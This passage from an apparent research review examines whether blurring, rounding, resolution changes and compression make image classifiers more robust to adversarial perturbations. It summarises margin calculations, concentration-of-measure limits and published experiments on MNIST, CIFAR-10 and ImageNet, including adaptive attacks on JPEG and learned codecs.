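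However, the example transfers poorly to blur, because deleting coordinates removes individual pixels, while blur removes wave patterns that each cover the whole image. Suppose the strong clue is a uniform change in brightness with an ℓ2 size of 1, spread over 1,001 pixels. Each pixel then changes by 0.032, which is also the ℓ∞ margin of a classifier that uses only this clue. If the weak clues are 1,000 other wave patterns with random signs, the mean-difference classifier that uses all the clues has an ℓ∞ margin of about 0.07. Removing the weak patterns would lower both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ margins.

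Blur does better when the strong clue is a smooth patch on a small part of the image. Suppose the class changes 100 neighbouring pixels by 0.1 each, and a faint alternating pattern of 0.05 covers another 1,000 pixels. The mean-difference classifier has an ℓ∞ margin of 3.5/60, or about 0.058. If blur erases the alternating pattern and leaves the patch nearly intact, the margin rises to about 0.1. The ℓ2 margin again falls, from 1.87 to about 1. Even when the strongest clue is a coarse pattern, whether blur widens the margin therefore depends on the attacker's norm and on how the clues are spread across the image.

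### Removing noise that training mistakes for signal

The case for blur is stronger when the patterns it removes carry no information about the class. Suppose each of 1,000 coordinates has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and only one also carries a signal, with mean 1 in one class and −1 in the other. An ideal classifier would use that coordinate alone and have a margin of 1.

A learner with only 100 examples has to estimate which coordinate matters. Suppose it flips the sign of the examples from the second class, averages all 100, and uses the average as its weights.

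1. The signal coordinate gets a weight of about 1.
2. Averaging 100 examples reduces the noise in each coordinate from 1 to 1/√100 = 0.1, so every useless coordinate gets a random weight of about 0.1.
3. The squared length of the weights is about 1 + 1,000 × 0.1² = 11.
4. The ℓ2 margin at the class centre is 1/√11 ≈ 0.30.

The classifier relies on 999 coordinates that correlated with the class in the training data only by chance, and the attacker can exploit all of them. If T keeps only 10 coordinates, including the one with the signal, the squared length falls to 1 + 10 × 0.01 = 1.1 and the margin rises to about 0.95. The error without an attack falls from 38 to 17 per cent. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, the robust risk falls from about 50 to 26 per cent, close to the ideal classifier's 24 per cent.

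Here simplification improves both accuracy and robustness. The gain is even larger in ℓ∞, where the margin rises from about 0.012 to 0.58. Rotating the coordinates does not change ℓ2 distances, so the ℓ2 result also applies if the 10 coordinates are coarse wave patterns and T is a blur that removes all other patterns.

More data would have the same effect. With 10,000 examples, the learner reaches a margin of 0.95 on all 1,000 coordinates without any simplification. T matches a hundredfold increase in data here because whoever chose it already knew roughly where the signal lay. Ten coordinates picked at random would include the signal only 1 per cent of the time, and the margin would be zero the rest of the time.

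This mechanism fits the large gap that Yang and colleagues found between training and test images under attack. It also fits Prach and Lampert's finding that the amount of training data matters most for robust performance. But experiments with filtered images show that CIFAR-10's fine patterns are not pure noise.

### Networks trained on filtered images

*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) describes an experiment in which a network was trained on CIFAR-10 images with their fine patterns removed. The filter kept only the discrete cosine transform coefficients in a 16 × 16 square of the lowest frequencies, a quarter of each image's total. The experiment then measured the network's margins on test images, meaning the smallest changes along selected frequency directions that changed the network's label.

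The margins along the removed high frequencies became large because those patterns never varied in the training images, so the network learned to ignore them. Its accuracy on unfiltered photographs was only about 3 percentage points lower than before. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 therefore produces a network that uses fine patterns to gain a little accuracy and is sensitive to small changes in them. This is closer to the example of many weak clues than to the pure-noise example.

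*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) reports the reverse experiment. It removed a 14 × 14 square of the lowest frequencies from the 28 × 28-pixel MNIST digits and trained a new network on what remained. The margin grew along the low frequencies, and the network used high-frequency features that had gone unused before. The new network still reached 98.7 per cent test accuracy.

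So margins grow along whichever directions the filter removes, fine or coarse. But an attacker can choose any direction and will look for the one with the smallest margin. Filtering therefore protects an image only if the network was weakest along the removed patterns and doesn't become equally weak along the patterns that remain.

### The theory that compression makes networks fragile

*An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) argues that the way classifiers compress their input unavoidably makes them vulnerable to adversarial examples. A network for MNIST, for example, reduces 784 pixel values to ten numbers. *Trust but Verify* (2019) describes this compression as a projection, in which a small change to the input can move the compressed values from one class's region to another's.

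*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that supposedly non-robust features may be fragments of robust ones, and that removing them from the data would be a mistake. The compression it describes happens inside the classifier, not in a blur or JPEG step before it. But the theory could still weaken the case for simplifying inputs, because a network can only use the information that T preserves.

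The argument for the theory compares two classifiers in d dimensions. The first is a network that uses only part of the available information. The second is the minimum-distance classifier, which knows all the data points and gives each input the label of the nearest one. In the main example, each data point is x = Az, where z has d entries, each +1 or −1, and A is a d × d matrix of independent Gaussian numbers. The label is the last entry of z.

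1. Gao and colleagues prove that points with different labels are, with high probability, at least α√d apart for some constant α. The minimum-distance classifier can therefore withstand ℓ2 changes of up to half that distance.
2. A linear network has to output exactly +1 or −1 on every data point, according to its label. Its output then cannot depend on the first d − 1 entries of z, so its weights must be perpendicular to the first d − 1 columns of A.
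3. Only one direction in d-dimensional space meets this condition. The last column of A has a length of about √d, but its component along this direction is a single Gaussian number, typically about 0.8 in size.
4. An attacker who pushes along this direction can therefore reverse the label with a change whose size does not grow with d.

The network's robustness is thus only about 1/√d of what the minimum-distance classifier achieves, or about 1/55 at d = 3,072. Gao and colleagues compare the two classifiers in the worst case. The older *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) instead shows that linear classifiers withstand random noise better than adversarial changes by a factor proportional to √d.

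For nonlinear networks, the analysis uses the angle θ between the direction in which the network's output changes fastest and the direction from an image to the nearest point of another class. If the output changes at a similar rate throughout the region, an attack needs to move the image only about cos θ times the distance to that point.

*Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the paper, reports results for ten trained linear networks at d = 12. In most of them, the measured ratio was close to the prediction. In one, for example, the predicted ratio was 0.148 and the measured ratio was 0.166. In another, the prediction was 0.074 but the measured ratio was 0.779, because training had produced different weights from those the theorem assumes. In the longer paper, only 20 of a further 50 training runs fitted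 all the data. In the 18 of these whose weights pointed in the expected direction, the average ratio was 0.36, compared with a prediction of 0.33.

These experiments with artificial data only go up to d = 17, where 1/√d is still 0.24, so they hardly test how robustness scales to thousands of dimensions. Gao and colleagues also report that compression ratios match attack sizes in networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet. That supports the formula with cos θ, but not the factor of 1/√d.

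The proofs also depend heavily on the demand for exact outputs. Another of their theorems concerns d random points, each in its own class, and a linear network that outputs exactly 1 for the right class and 0 for all others. A perturbation of constant size makes it misclassify, although the points are about √(2d) apart. Yet the minimum-distance classifier for these points is also linear. It picks the class i with the highest value of xᵢ·x − ‖xᵢ‖²/2, which is a weighted sum plus a constant. A linear network with suitable constants could therefore be as robust as the optimum if it did not have to output exact zeros. A further theorem by Gao and colleagues, which doesn't require exact outputs, bounds the necessary perturbation by the length of the image's projection onto the plane of two weight vectors. This projection is short only if those vectors point in poor directions.

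The minimum-distance classifier also reduces d numbers to a single label, so compression itself can't be the cause of fragility. Fragility depends on which direction the classifier relies on, and cos θ describes this well in both earlier examples.

With many weak clues, the class centres differ along μ. The mean-difference classifier uses exactly that direction, so cos θ = 1 and its ℓ2 margin is 1.87. Deleting the weak coordinates leaves only the first, for which cos θ = 1/1.87 ≈ 0.53, so the margin falls to 1.87 cos θ = 1. Gao and colleagues warn about this loss. In the extreme case, where there are d equally strong clues and the classifier uses only one, its ℓ2 margin shrinks by a factor of exactly √d.

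Their theory measures attacks in ℓ2, and the factor may not hold for ℓ∞. With d equal clues of 0.05, the ℓ∞ margin is 0.05 whether the classifier uses one clue or all of them. With one strong clue and many weak ones, the ℓ∞ margin grows when the weak ones disappear. The two results are compatible because they concern different attackers.

With 999 useless coordinates, the learner's weights point mostly in random directions, and cos θ is only 0.30. Keeping 10 coordinates raises cos θ to 0.95. Simplifying the input reduces the harmful kind of compression here because it stops the network from relying on the wrong direction. In ℓ2, T therefore widens the margin if the gain from turning the learned direction towards the real difference between the classes exceeds the loss from removing any of that difference.

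### When rounding absorbs the perturbation

Unlike blur, rounding can remove a small perturbation entirely. If every pixel value is far enough from a rounding threshold, T(x′) equals T(x), so even a very fragile network gives the same answer with and without the attack.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, work out when this happens. Their T replaces each pixel with the nearest value from a short list of codewords. The attacker knows both T and the network, and changes the image before T is applied, altering each pixel value by no more than a fixed amount (an ℓ∞ budget).

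In their idealized model, every image starts as a pattern of true codewords that are at least Γ apart. Each pixel then moves away from its codeword by a random amount of at most Γ/8. The defender doesn't know the codewords, so it estimates them from training images by repeatedly picking the most common pixel value and discarding all values close to it. With enough data, every estimate lies within a small distance ν of the true codeword. If Γ is greater than 16ν, the defence withstands any attack with a budget of up to 5ν, provided the network tolerates errors of up to ν in the codewords.

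The constants follow from adding distances. After the attack, a pixel is at most Γ/8 + 5ν from its true codeword, and so at most Γ/8 + 6ν from that codeword's estimate. It is at least 7Γ/8 − 6ν from the estimate of any other codeword. The distance to the right estimate is smaller whenever Γ exceeds 16ν, so T still assigns the pixel to the right codeword. For example, if the true codewords are black (0) and white (1) and each estimate is within 0.06 of its codeword, the defence withstands any change of up to 0.3 per pixel.

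MNIST comes close to this model because nearly all its pixels are almost black or almost white. Chen and colleagues tested simple rounding on MNIST and four other datasets, including Fashion-MNIST and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Rounding gives an attacker no useful gradient, so the attack used a smooth approximation of T to decide which way to change each pixel. The table gives the results for networks that were trained normally and not retrained on rounded images.

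| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Levels | Accuracy without → with rounding | Under attack without → with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2 | 99.2% → 98.8% | 0% → 75.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 2 | 91.2% → 77.2% | 0% → 38.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 8 | 95.0% → 83.7% | 4.2% → 9.1% |
| GTSRB | 8/255 | 8 | 97.4% → 95.1% | 7.8% → 18.3% |
| ImageNet | 1/255 | 8 | 94.5% → 88.1% | 27.5% → 30.8% |

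Rounding barely lowers clean accuracy on MNIST and stops most attacks, even at a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it lowers clean accuracy by 11 percentage points and raises accuracy under attack by only 5. The ImageNet attack took a single step, so a stronger attack would probably have lowered both ImageNet figures.

Retraining the CIFAR-10 network on images with two levels gave a better result, with accuracy of 80.4 per cent without an attack and 46.4 per cent under attack. However, the attack budget was very small, and accuracy without an attack fell by nearly 15 points. When the network was already adversarially trained, rounding raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 45.5 to at most 47.2 per cent, at a budget of 8/255. On Fashion-MNIST, rounding lowered accuracy under attack from 71.5 to 66.5 per cent.

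Choosing codewords to suit the data didn't help much with complicated images. With 300 colours that a clustering method selected from CIFAR-10, the accuracy of an ordinary network without retraining fell from 92.7 per cent to 8.6 per cent under attack.

For MNIST, Chen and colleagues could prove that individual images were robust, as well as test them with attacks. They listed the codewords each pixel could reach within the budget, formed every combination, and checked whether the network labelled them all correctly. At a budget of 0.1, this method certified 96.4 per cent of 10,000 test images, compared with 94.2 per cent for the best earlier method they cite. At 0.3 it certified only 4.3 per cent, mostly because there were too many combinations to check.

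The number of possible codeword combinations also shows how much harder CIFAR-10 is. In the median MNIST image, an attacker can change the codeword of only 47 of the 784 pixels, which gives 2⁴⁷, or about 10¹⁴, combinations. With 300 codewords, the corresponding figure for CIFAR-10 is about 300²⁷⁶, or 10⁶⁸⁴. The CIFAR-10 training images contain about 4 million distinct colours, and Chen and colleagues found no clear clusters among them, so a few widely spaced codewords lose too much detail, while many closely spaced ones leave most pixels near a threshold.

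Chen and colleagues conclude that rounding is unlikely to protect a fragile network except on the simplest datasets. They argue this informally and illustrate it with one-pixel images whose class alternates between narrow neighbouring intervals of brightness, so that few codewords give poor accuracy and many give poor robustness. But neighbouring classes touch in this example, so no defence could do well once the budget matched the width of an interval. CIFAR-10 classes, however, are at least 0.212 apart in the images that Yang and colleagues measured. That distance is between whole images, and rounding each pixel separately cannot use it unless the individual pixel values also form clusters.

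## Are simpler datasets easier to defend?

Networks are easier to defend on handwritten digits than on photographs, but nobody has shown that concentration is the reason. Digits also differ from photographs in their pixel values, in the distance between classes and in how hard they are to classify without an attack. Studies that alter one dataset and keep its labels are more informative.

### Enlarged digits

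Shafahi and colleagues enlarge 28 × 28 MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. At b = 2, a digit has 56 × 56 pixels, or 3,136 values instead of 784. Enlarging adds no detail, so it changes only the resolution.

Their Theorem 5 describes how the limit on all classifiers changes with b. Suppose that, for every classifier of the small digits, a random image of class c has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε with probability at least p. Then the same is true of every classifier of the enlarged digits, with bε in place of ε, and the converse also holds. The proof builds a classifier for one size out of a classifier for the other.

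1. Take any classifier of large digits. Enlarging a small digit and passing it to this classifier gives a classifier of small digits, which an attacker can fool with a change of size ε. Enlarging repeats each changed value b² times, so the change to the large digit has size bε, and it fools the large classifier.
2. For the converse, take any classifier of small digits. Averaging each block of a large digit and passing on the result gives a classifier of large digits, which an attacker can fool with a change of size bε. Averaging shrinks that change to at most ε, and it fools the small classifier.

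The ℓ2 limit of bε applies to a change spread over b² times as many values, so the mean squared change per value stays the same and the enlarged digits are no harder to attack in any useful sense. In ℓ∞, neither enlarging nor averaging increases a change, so the limit remains ε. Yet the enlarged digits are as concentrated as a distribution can be, because they lie on a surface with no volume in the larger cube.

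Not all trained networks followed the theorem. Shafahi and colleagues plotted the share of digits an attacker could get misclassified at each perturbation budget. After ordinary training, networks for larger digits were far easier to fool than the network for small digits. The larger-digit networks could have matched it by averaging each block of pixels, so Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to training.

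After adversarial training, the curve doubled in width from 28 × 28 digits to 56 × 56, and doubled again from 56 × 56 to 112 × 112. Each network also went abruptly from very robust to very vulnerable as the budget passed a threshold, which is how the cube theorem's guarantee behaves. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these networks were close to the fundamental limit. The doubling is weak evidence for this, because networks with half the best possible margin at every size would also show it.

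### MNIST against CIFAR-10

Shafahi and colleagues also compared the 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10, whose photographs have 3,072 values. Both datasets have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute the difference at least partly to CIFAR-10's lower density peak U_c, which would lower the fundamental limit on robustness for photographs.

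The comparison rules out the number of dimensions as the explanation, but many others remain. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so rounding can remove a small change, as Chen and colleagues found. Yang and colleagues found that the closest pair of MNIST classes was more than three times as far apart in ℓ∞ as the closest pair in CIFAR-10. Photographs also vary in pose, lighting and background, so a network may need more examples to learn them robustly. The dimensions also match only in part, since an enlarged digit still contains only 784 independent values.

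### Changing the pixel values but not the content

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 while keeping the images recognisable. They trained new networks on each altered version and attacked them on that same version, so the attacker changes the altered image T(x) rather than the original x.

The single-pixel and average-brightness rules from earlier motivate the experiment. If static images fill the cube evenly, an invertible map can turn the single-pixel task into the average-brightness task. The best classifier for each task makes no ordinary errors, but an ℓ∞ attacker can fool the average-brightness classifier far more often.

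Ding and colleagues made MNIST digits less black and white by averaging each pixel with its neighbours, then keeping the larger of the average and the original value. With a 3 × 3 filter, a black pixel beside a straight white edge becomes 0.33, while white pixels stay white. This gives the strokes a grey border, whereas a plain blur would also dim them. The team also made a version with every pixel rounded to 0 or 1.

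For CIFAR-10, they pushed pixel values away from the middle of the range, using

x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p).

Setting p = 2 leaves the image unchanged. At p = 4, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.72, and at p = 16 it becomes 0.91. An infinite p turns every value into 0 or 1. Setting p = 1 instead moves values toward 0.5, so 0.6 becomes 0.52.

The table shows test accuracy. The last two columns are for adversarially trained networks, with ℓ∞ perturbation limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

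| Version | Ordinary training, no attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed 5 × 5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed 8 × 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
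| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, infinite p | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Smoothing the digits is close to a direct test of whether blurred data are easier to defend. It made the digits harder to defend, lowering accuracy under attack by 12 percentage points, although ordinary networks classified the smoothed digits almost as well as before. Saturating the photographs raised accuracy under attack by up to 36 points.

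Accuracy under attack did not track how concentrated the distribution was. An even spread is the least concentrated distribution possible, so if pixel values began evenly spread, both p = 1 and p = 4 would make them more concentrated. Yet accuracy under attack fell at p = 1 and rose at p = 4. At p = 1, most differences between pixel values near the middle of the range shrink while the attack budget stays fixed, as when an image loses contrast.

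Rounding explains much of the gain at the other extreme. If every value is 0 or 1, a classifier can round the attacked image and recover the original exactly at any ℓ∞ budget below 0.5. An ordinary network with a rounding step in front would therefore keep its 98.5 per cent accuracy on the two-level digits. On smoothed digits, the attacker can push a halo value of 0.33 past the midpoint, so rounding no longer works.

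The same reasoning shows that a better classifier exists at p = 4 than the one adversarial training found. CIFAR-10 has 256 levels per value, and saturation moves the two middle ones to 0.469 and 0.531. An attacker with a budget of 0.0312, just under the 0.0314 in the experiment, cannot move any value across 0.5. Rounding each value to 0 or 1 and then using the ordinary network for infinite p would therefore give 80.3 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with the 64.0 per cent that adversarial training reached.

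Ding and colleagues tested two other explanations. One was that saturated images are harder to attack because they lie near the corners of the cube, which leaves less room for perturbations inside it. The average volume available for a perturbation is about 2²⁹⁸⁸ times smaller for the fully saturated photographs than for the originals. But when they let the attacker leave the cube, accuracy on the fully saturated photographs fell only from 79.7 to 79.4 per cent, so the smaller volume does not explain their robustness.

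The distance between classes does not determine robustness alone either. Ding and colleagues measured it in ℓ2, from the images closest to other classes, and found that it mostly rose and fell with accuracy under attack. They then lowered the contrast of the original and two-level digits until their distance matched the 7.12 of digits smoothed with a 3 × 3 filter. Accuracy under attack still differed: 91.3 per cent for the smoothed digits, 94.6 per cent for the originals and 98.6 per cent for the two-level digits.

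Reducing images to outlines can make them harder to classify but easier to defend. Ding and colleagues did this with an edge detector on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92.7 to 88.3 per cent, but an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack rose from 65.3 to 86.6 per cent. The outlines contain less information than the original images, but they also have only two pixel values, so the experiment can't show whether simplicity or rounding caused the improvement.

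Saturation also helped networks generalize. On the original photographs, accuracy under attack was 90.3 per cent for training images and 43.2 per cent for test images. At p = 8, the figures were 99.8 and 78.1 per cent. More training data kept raising test accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, whereas on MNIST the benefit stopped at about 27,000 images. A network's accuracy under attack on a new dataset is therefore weak evidence of the limit that applies to all classifiers.

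### Estimating the limit from samples

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated such a limit from image data by measuring the concentration of the data distribution. If a classifier errs on at least a share α of images, its lowest possible robust risk depends on how little a set of that size can grow when it is expanded to include every point within the allowed perturbation distance.

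To find a slow-growing set for ℓ∞ attacks, they look for dense clusters and put the errors elsewhere.

1. They rank the images by ℓ1 distance to their 50th nearest neighbour and keep the densest share q.
2. A clustering method divides these images into T groups, and they draw a box around each group.
3. They widen every box by ε on all sides. The error region is everything outside the widened boxes.
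4. Expanding the error region by ε brings it back to the original boxes, so only images inside those boxes are safe.
5. They adjust q until the error region holds at least a share α of the images, and choose the T that gives the lowest risk on test images.

For ℓ2 attacks, the error region consists of balls centred on training images. Both estimates provably converge to the true concentration as the numbers of images and shapes grow. The theorem requires at least T⁴ images, where T is the number of shapes. The CIFAR-10 experiment uses T = 40, which would require about 2.6 million images, but the dataset has only 60,000. A better search could also find a region that grows more slowly, so the true limit may be lower than the estimate.

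The table compares these regions with some of the most robust networks of the time. Each cell gives the error without an attack, followed by the error under attack.

| Dataset and budget | Estimated region | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1.35% → 8.28% | 1.20% → 10.70% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | 1.08% → 2.12% | 1.00% → 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 14.22% → 29.21% | 12.70% → 52.96% |

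The MNIST network was within 3 percentage points of the estimated limit in ℓ∞, while the CIFAR-10 network was nearly 24 points away. The CIFAR-10 network dates from 2018, but the best result Yang and colleagues reported on that dataset two years later still had an error of 47.7 per cent under attack. Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure cannot be the only reason for the failures.

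The estimates give some support to the idea that simpler datasets have more favourable limits. SVHN and CIFAR-10 images have the same number of dimensions, but the house numbers in SVHN needed fewer bits under the generative model of Nalisnick and colleagues. At a budget of 0.03, the SVHN error region grew from 8.6 to 13.8 per cent of test images. At 0.031, a CIFAR-10 region grew from 5.9 to 18.1 per cent. The direction of this difference fits the argument, but it comes from one pair of datasets and an imperfect search.

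The estimated region shows only where a classifier's errors could lie, and someone would still need to train a network that errs there and nowhere else. The method sets no limit on the robustness of a classifier with no ordinary errors.

### Are photographs localized?

Those estimates used small images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, published in June 2026, compares the same images at several resolutions and is the fullest test so far. Its three datasets are VegSeed, with 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes; Food-30, with 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, with 17,411 synthetic images that a network must trace to one of ten image generators.

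The first experiment tests whether each class is localized, or concentrated in a small volume. It measures this using a box around the images of a class, with sides along the directions in which the images vary most and least. If the box has volume V in n dimensions, its localization is λ = −ln(V)/n. A λ of 0.80 means that the sides of the box have a geometric mean length of about 0.45, and a λ of 2.91 means a length of about 0.05.

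A box has zero volume unless the sample contains more images than dimensions. At 96 × 96 pixels, each image has n = 27,648 dimensions, but VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class. The experiment therefore uses flipped, rotated, cropped, filtered and compressed copies to reach at least 30,000 images per class. The table shows how λ changes between 32 × 32 and 96 × 96 pixels.

| Dataset | Average class | Whole dataset |
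|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 → 2.91 | 0.43 → 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 → 2.27 | 0.65 → 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 → 2.70 | 1.17 → 2.46 |

If these figures are roughly right, the cube theorem guarantees nothing for photographs. A class with λ = 0.80 has a density peak of at least e^(0.80n), and the guarantee would apply only from a mean squared change of about 0.25 per value. A change that large could turn any image plain grey. Real attacks need a mean squared change of about 0.0001 or less.

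However, the sampling makes λ look larger than it is, especially at high resolution. With barely more images than dimensions, the sample greatly understates the spread of the data in some directions. For independent Gaussian data, this effect alone would raise λ by about 0.37 between the two sizes. The observed rises are 1.4 to 2.1, so most of the increase would remain after this correction. But a hundred altered copies of one photograph are not independent, so the true effect could be larger. A new photograph at 96 × 96 pixels would also probably fall outside the box, whereas the definition of localization requires a region that holds most of the class.

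Most of the localization is common to all images in a dataset. On VegSeed at 96 × 96 pixels, λ is 2.31 for all seeds together and 2.91 for an average class. As resolution rises, neighbouring pixels become more alike regardless of what an image shows, which shrinks the box without moving the classes apart. According to the paper, testing whether the classes also occupy separate regions is generally intractable.

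### Attacks at higher resolution

The second experiment trains separate networks on the same datasets at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. At each resolution, it combines four network designs with four kinds of training or defence, which gives 64 networks per dataset. An ℓ2 attack then searches for the smallest change that fools the network on each image it classified correctly.

The table gives the change needed to fool the most robust network on 90 per cent of these images. The second column shows the root mean square change per value, and the last column shows the total ℓ2 size of that change.

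| Dataset | Change per value, 64 → 400 pixels | Fall in mean squared change | ℓ2 size, 64 → 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6/255 → 1.7/255 | 15-fold | 2.9 → 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5/255 → 1.9/255 | 6-fold | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2/255 → 0.5/255 | 22-fold | 0.9 → 1.3 |

Higher resolution made attacks less visible on all three datasets, even though the classes seemed to be becoming more localized, as measured by λ. The paper reports the same trend across network designs and defences. Visibility fell most on ResynthDB, where the clues to an image's generator are probably faint.

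The total ℓ2 size of the change rose on every dataset, so the larger images were harder to attack by that measure. But it grew by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.6. If photographs behaved like enlarged digits at their limit, it would have grown 6.25-fold and the mean squared change would have stayed the same.

A larger network input cannot fully explain the difference. One of the four designs, based on the image encoder CLIP, first resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels. On Food-30, the mean squared change needed to fool its undefended version still fell by a factor of 6.5. Attackers change the image before it is resized, so higher resolution gives them more patterns to choose from.

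The results were similar when the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label. On VegSeed, such an attack needed 3.8 times the mean squared change of an ordinary attack at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400. On ResynthDB, the ratio had no steady trend. The paper proves that the extra change needed becomes negligible as n grows, if every label covers a fixed minimum share of the cube and the density peaks stay bounded. For example, if each of 15 labels covers a fifteenth of the cube, the extra ℓ2 distance is only about 0.93 in any dimension. But the paper's measurements of λ suggest the density peaks are not bounded, so the proof does not explain the experiments.

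The paper leaves open whether the trend comes from geometry, the distribution of photographs or the networks. A classifier could use the averaging step in Theorem 5 to reduce 400-pixel photographs to 64 pixels, then apply the 64-pixel network. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared change, so by that measure this classifier would be at least as hard to fool as the 64-pixel network alone. The best possible robustness therefore cannot fall as resolution rises, and the decline must come from the classifiers that training finds.

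This assumes that the small images are true averages of the large ones. The experiment used bilinear interpolation, which in some software reads only the four pixels nearest each sampling point. In that case, an attacker who knew which pixels were read could concentrate the whole change on them, and shrinking the image would offer much less protection.

Averaging also removes detail. The 64-pixel networks were generally less accurate without an attack, and the high-resolution networks could still have lower robust risk against very small perturbations. Shrinking a photograph first would help only when the attacker can make perturbations large enough for the gain in robustness to outweigh the lost detail.

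## How have blurring and compression fared against attackers who know about them?

Ordinary compression has fared badly. An attacker who takes JPEG into account can get nearly every image misclassified, even at budgets where an attacker unaware of it achieves little. A few newer methods, such as diffusion models and codecs that fill in realistic detail, keep part of their accuracy, but this seems to come from mechanisms other than concentration. Researchers have also mostly tested these methods with classifiers trained on ordinary images, whereas step 4 of the argument concerns classifiers trained on simplified ones.

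### JPEG under attack

Most attacks follow a gradient, which measures how a network's error changes with small changes to each pixel. The attacker moves the image in the direction that increases the error, recomputes the gradient and repeats, while staying within the budget. JPEG obstructs this by rounding coefficients. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded coefficients unchanged, so the gradient through the encoder is zero almost everywhere.

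Early tests therefore made JPEG look strong. Dziugaite and colleagues studied it in 2016, and Xu and colleagues proposed feature squeezing in 2017. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* then argued that JPEG was a very effective defence. According to *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), Shin and Song later bypassed it entirely by making JPEG differentiable, so that gradients could pass through. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner proposed a more general method, in which the attacker runs the real defence to get the classifier's prediction and uses a smooth substitute only to compute the gradient.

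Räber and colleagues measured how much an attacker's knowledge of the defence matters by placing JPEG in front of ResNet-50, a standard network, without retraining it. Without an attack, the network labelled 70.3 per cent of the compressed ImageNet photographs correctly. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, an oblivious attack, which does not account for JPEG, lowered this only to 65.7 per cent, but the strongest adaptive attack, which does, lowered it to 5.2 per cent. At 8/255, the figures were 60.8 and 0.2 per cent. JPEG thus erases perturbations made without accounting for it, but leaves the network with almost no margin against adaptive ones.

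Work by Jetley and colleagues suggests why so many perturbations survive. They searched for the directions in pixel space along which a network's decision boundaries curve most. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, adding one such pattern, a mild diamond striping, changed the predicted label of an image from "deer" to "frog" and pushed other randomly chosen images towards "frog" too. Because the network also relies on these directions to classify, any simplification of the image that keeps the network accurate must keep many of them, and an adaptive attacker can confine the whole perturbation to those. Retraining might change which directions the network uses, but they did not test this for JPEG or blur.

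### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

A classifier can withstand an attack because its gradient is useless to the attacker, even though a small change to the input would still fool it. Researchers call this gradient masking. It makes accuracy under attack look much better than the classifier's true robust risk implies.

Räber and colleagues tested Hyperprior, a codec built from neural networks. When Hyperprior compressed the images first, ResNet-50 was 78.7 per cent accurate without an attack and 78.8 per cent accurate when the attacker followed gradients through the codec at 4/255. Replacing those gradients with random numbers hardly changed the result, which suggests that they gave the attacker little useful information. When the researchers instead computed gradients through a second network trained to imitate Hyperprior, accuracy fell to 1.0 per cent.

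Repeated JPEG compression can also seem more robust than it is. When the defence compressed each image 50 times and the attacker followed gradients through all 50 rounds, accuracy was 67.9 per cent at a perturbation budget of 8/255. When the attacker modelled only one round, accuracy fell to 7.1 per cent, close to the 5.5 per cent for a defence with a single round. The less exact model produced a stronger attack because the gradient through one round still carried useful information.

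### Codecs that fill in realistic detail

Räber and colleagues argue that compression resists strong attacks only when its output looks realistic. A conventional codec is designed to keep each decoded image close to the original. At a low file size it cannot preserve every texture, so it may smooth over a tree's leaves. A codec trained for realism is also designed to make its decoded images, as a group, resemble natural photographs, so it fills in plausible leaves, although they may not match the original ones.

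Two of the codecs they tested, CRDR and MRIC, have a setting that controls realism. HiFiC is a realistic counterpart to Hyperprior, while ELIC and JPEG have no realistic version in the comparison. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The last column shows accuracy under the most damaging adaptive attack they ran, though they tried fewer kinds on MRIC than on the others.

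| Codec | No attack | Oblivious attack | Strongest adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 5.2% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 1.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 59.5% | 11.8% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 58.8% | 16.4% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% |
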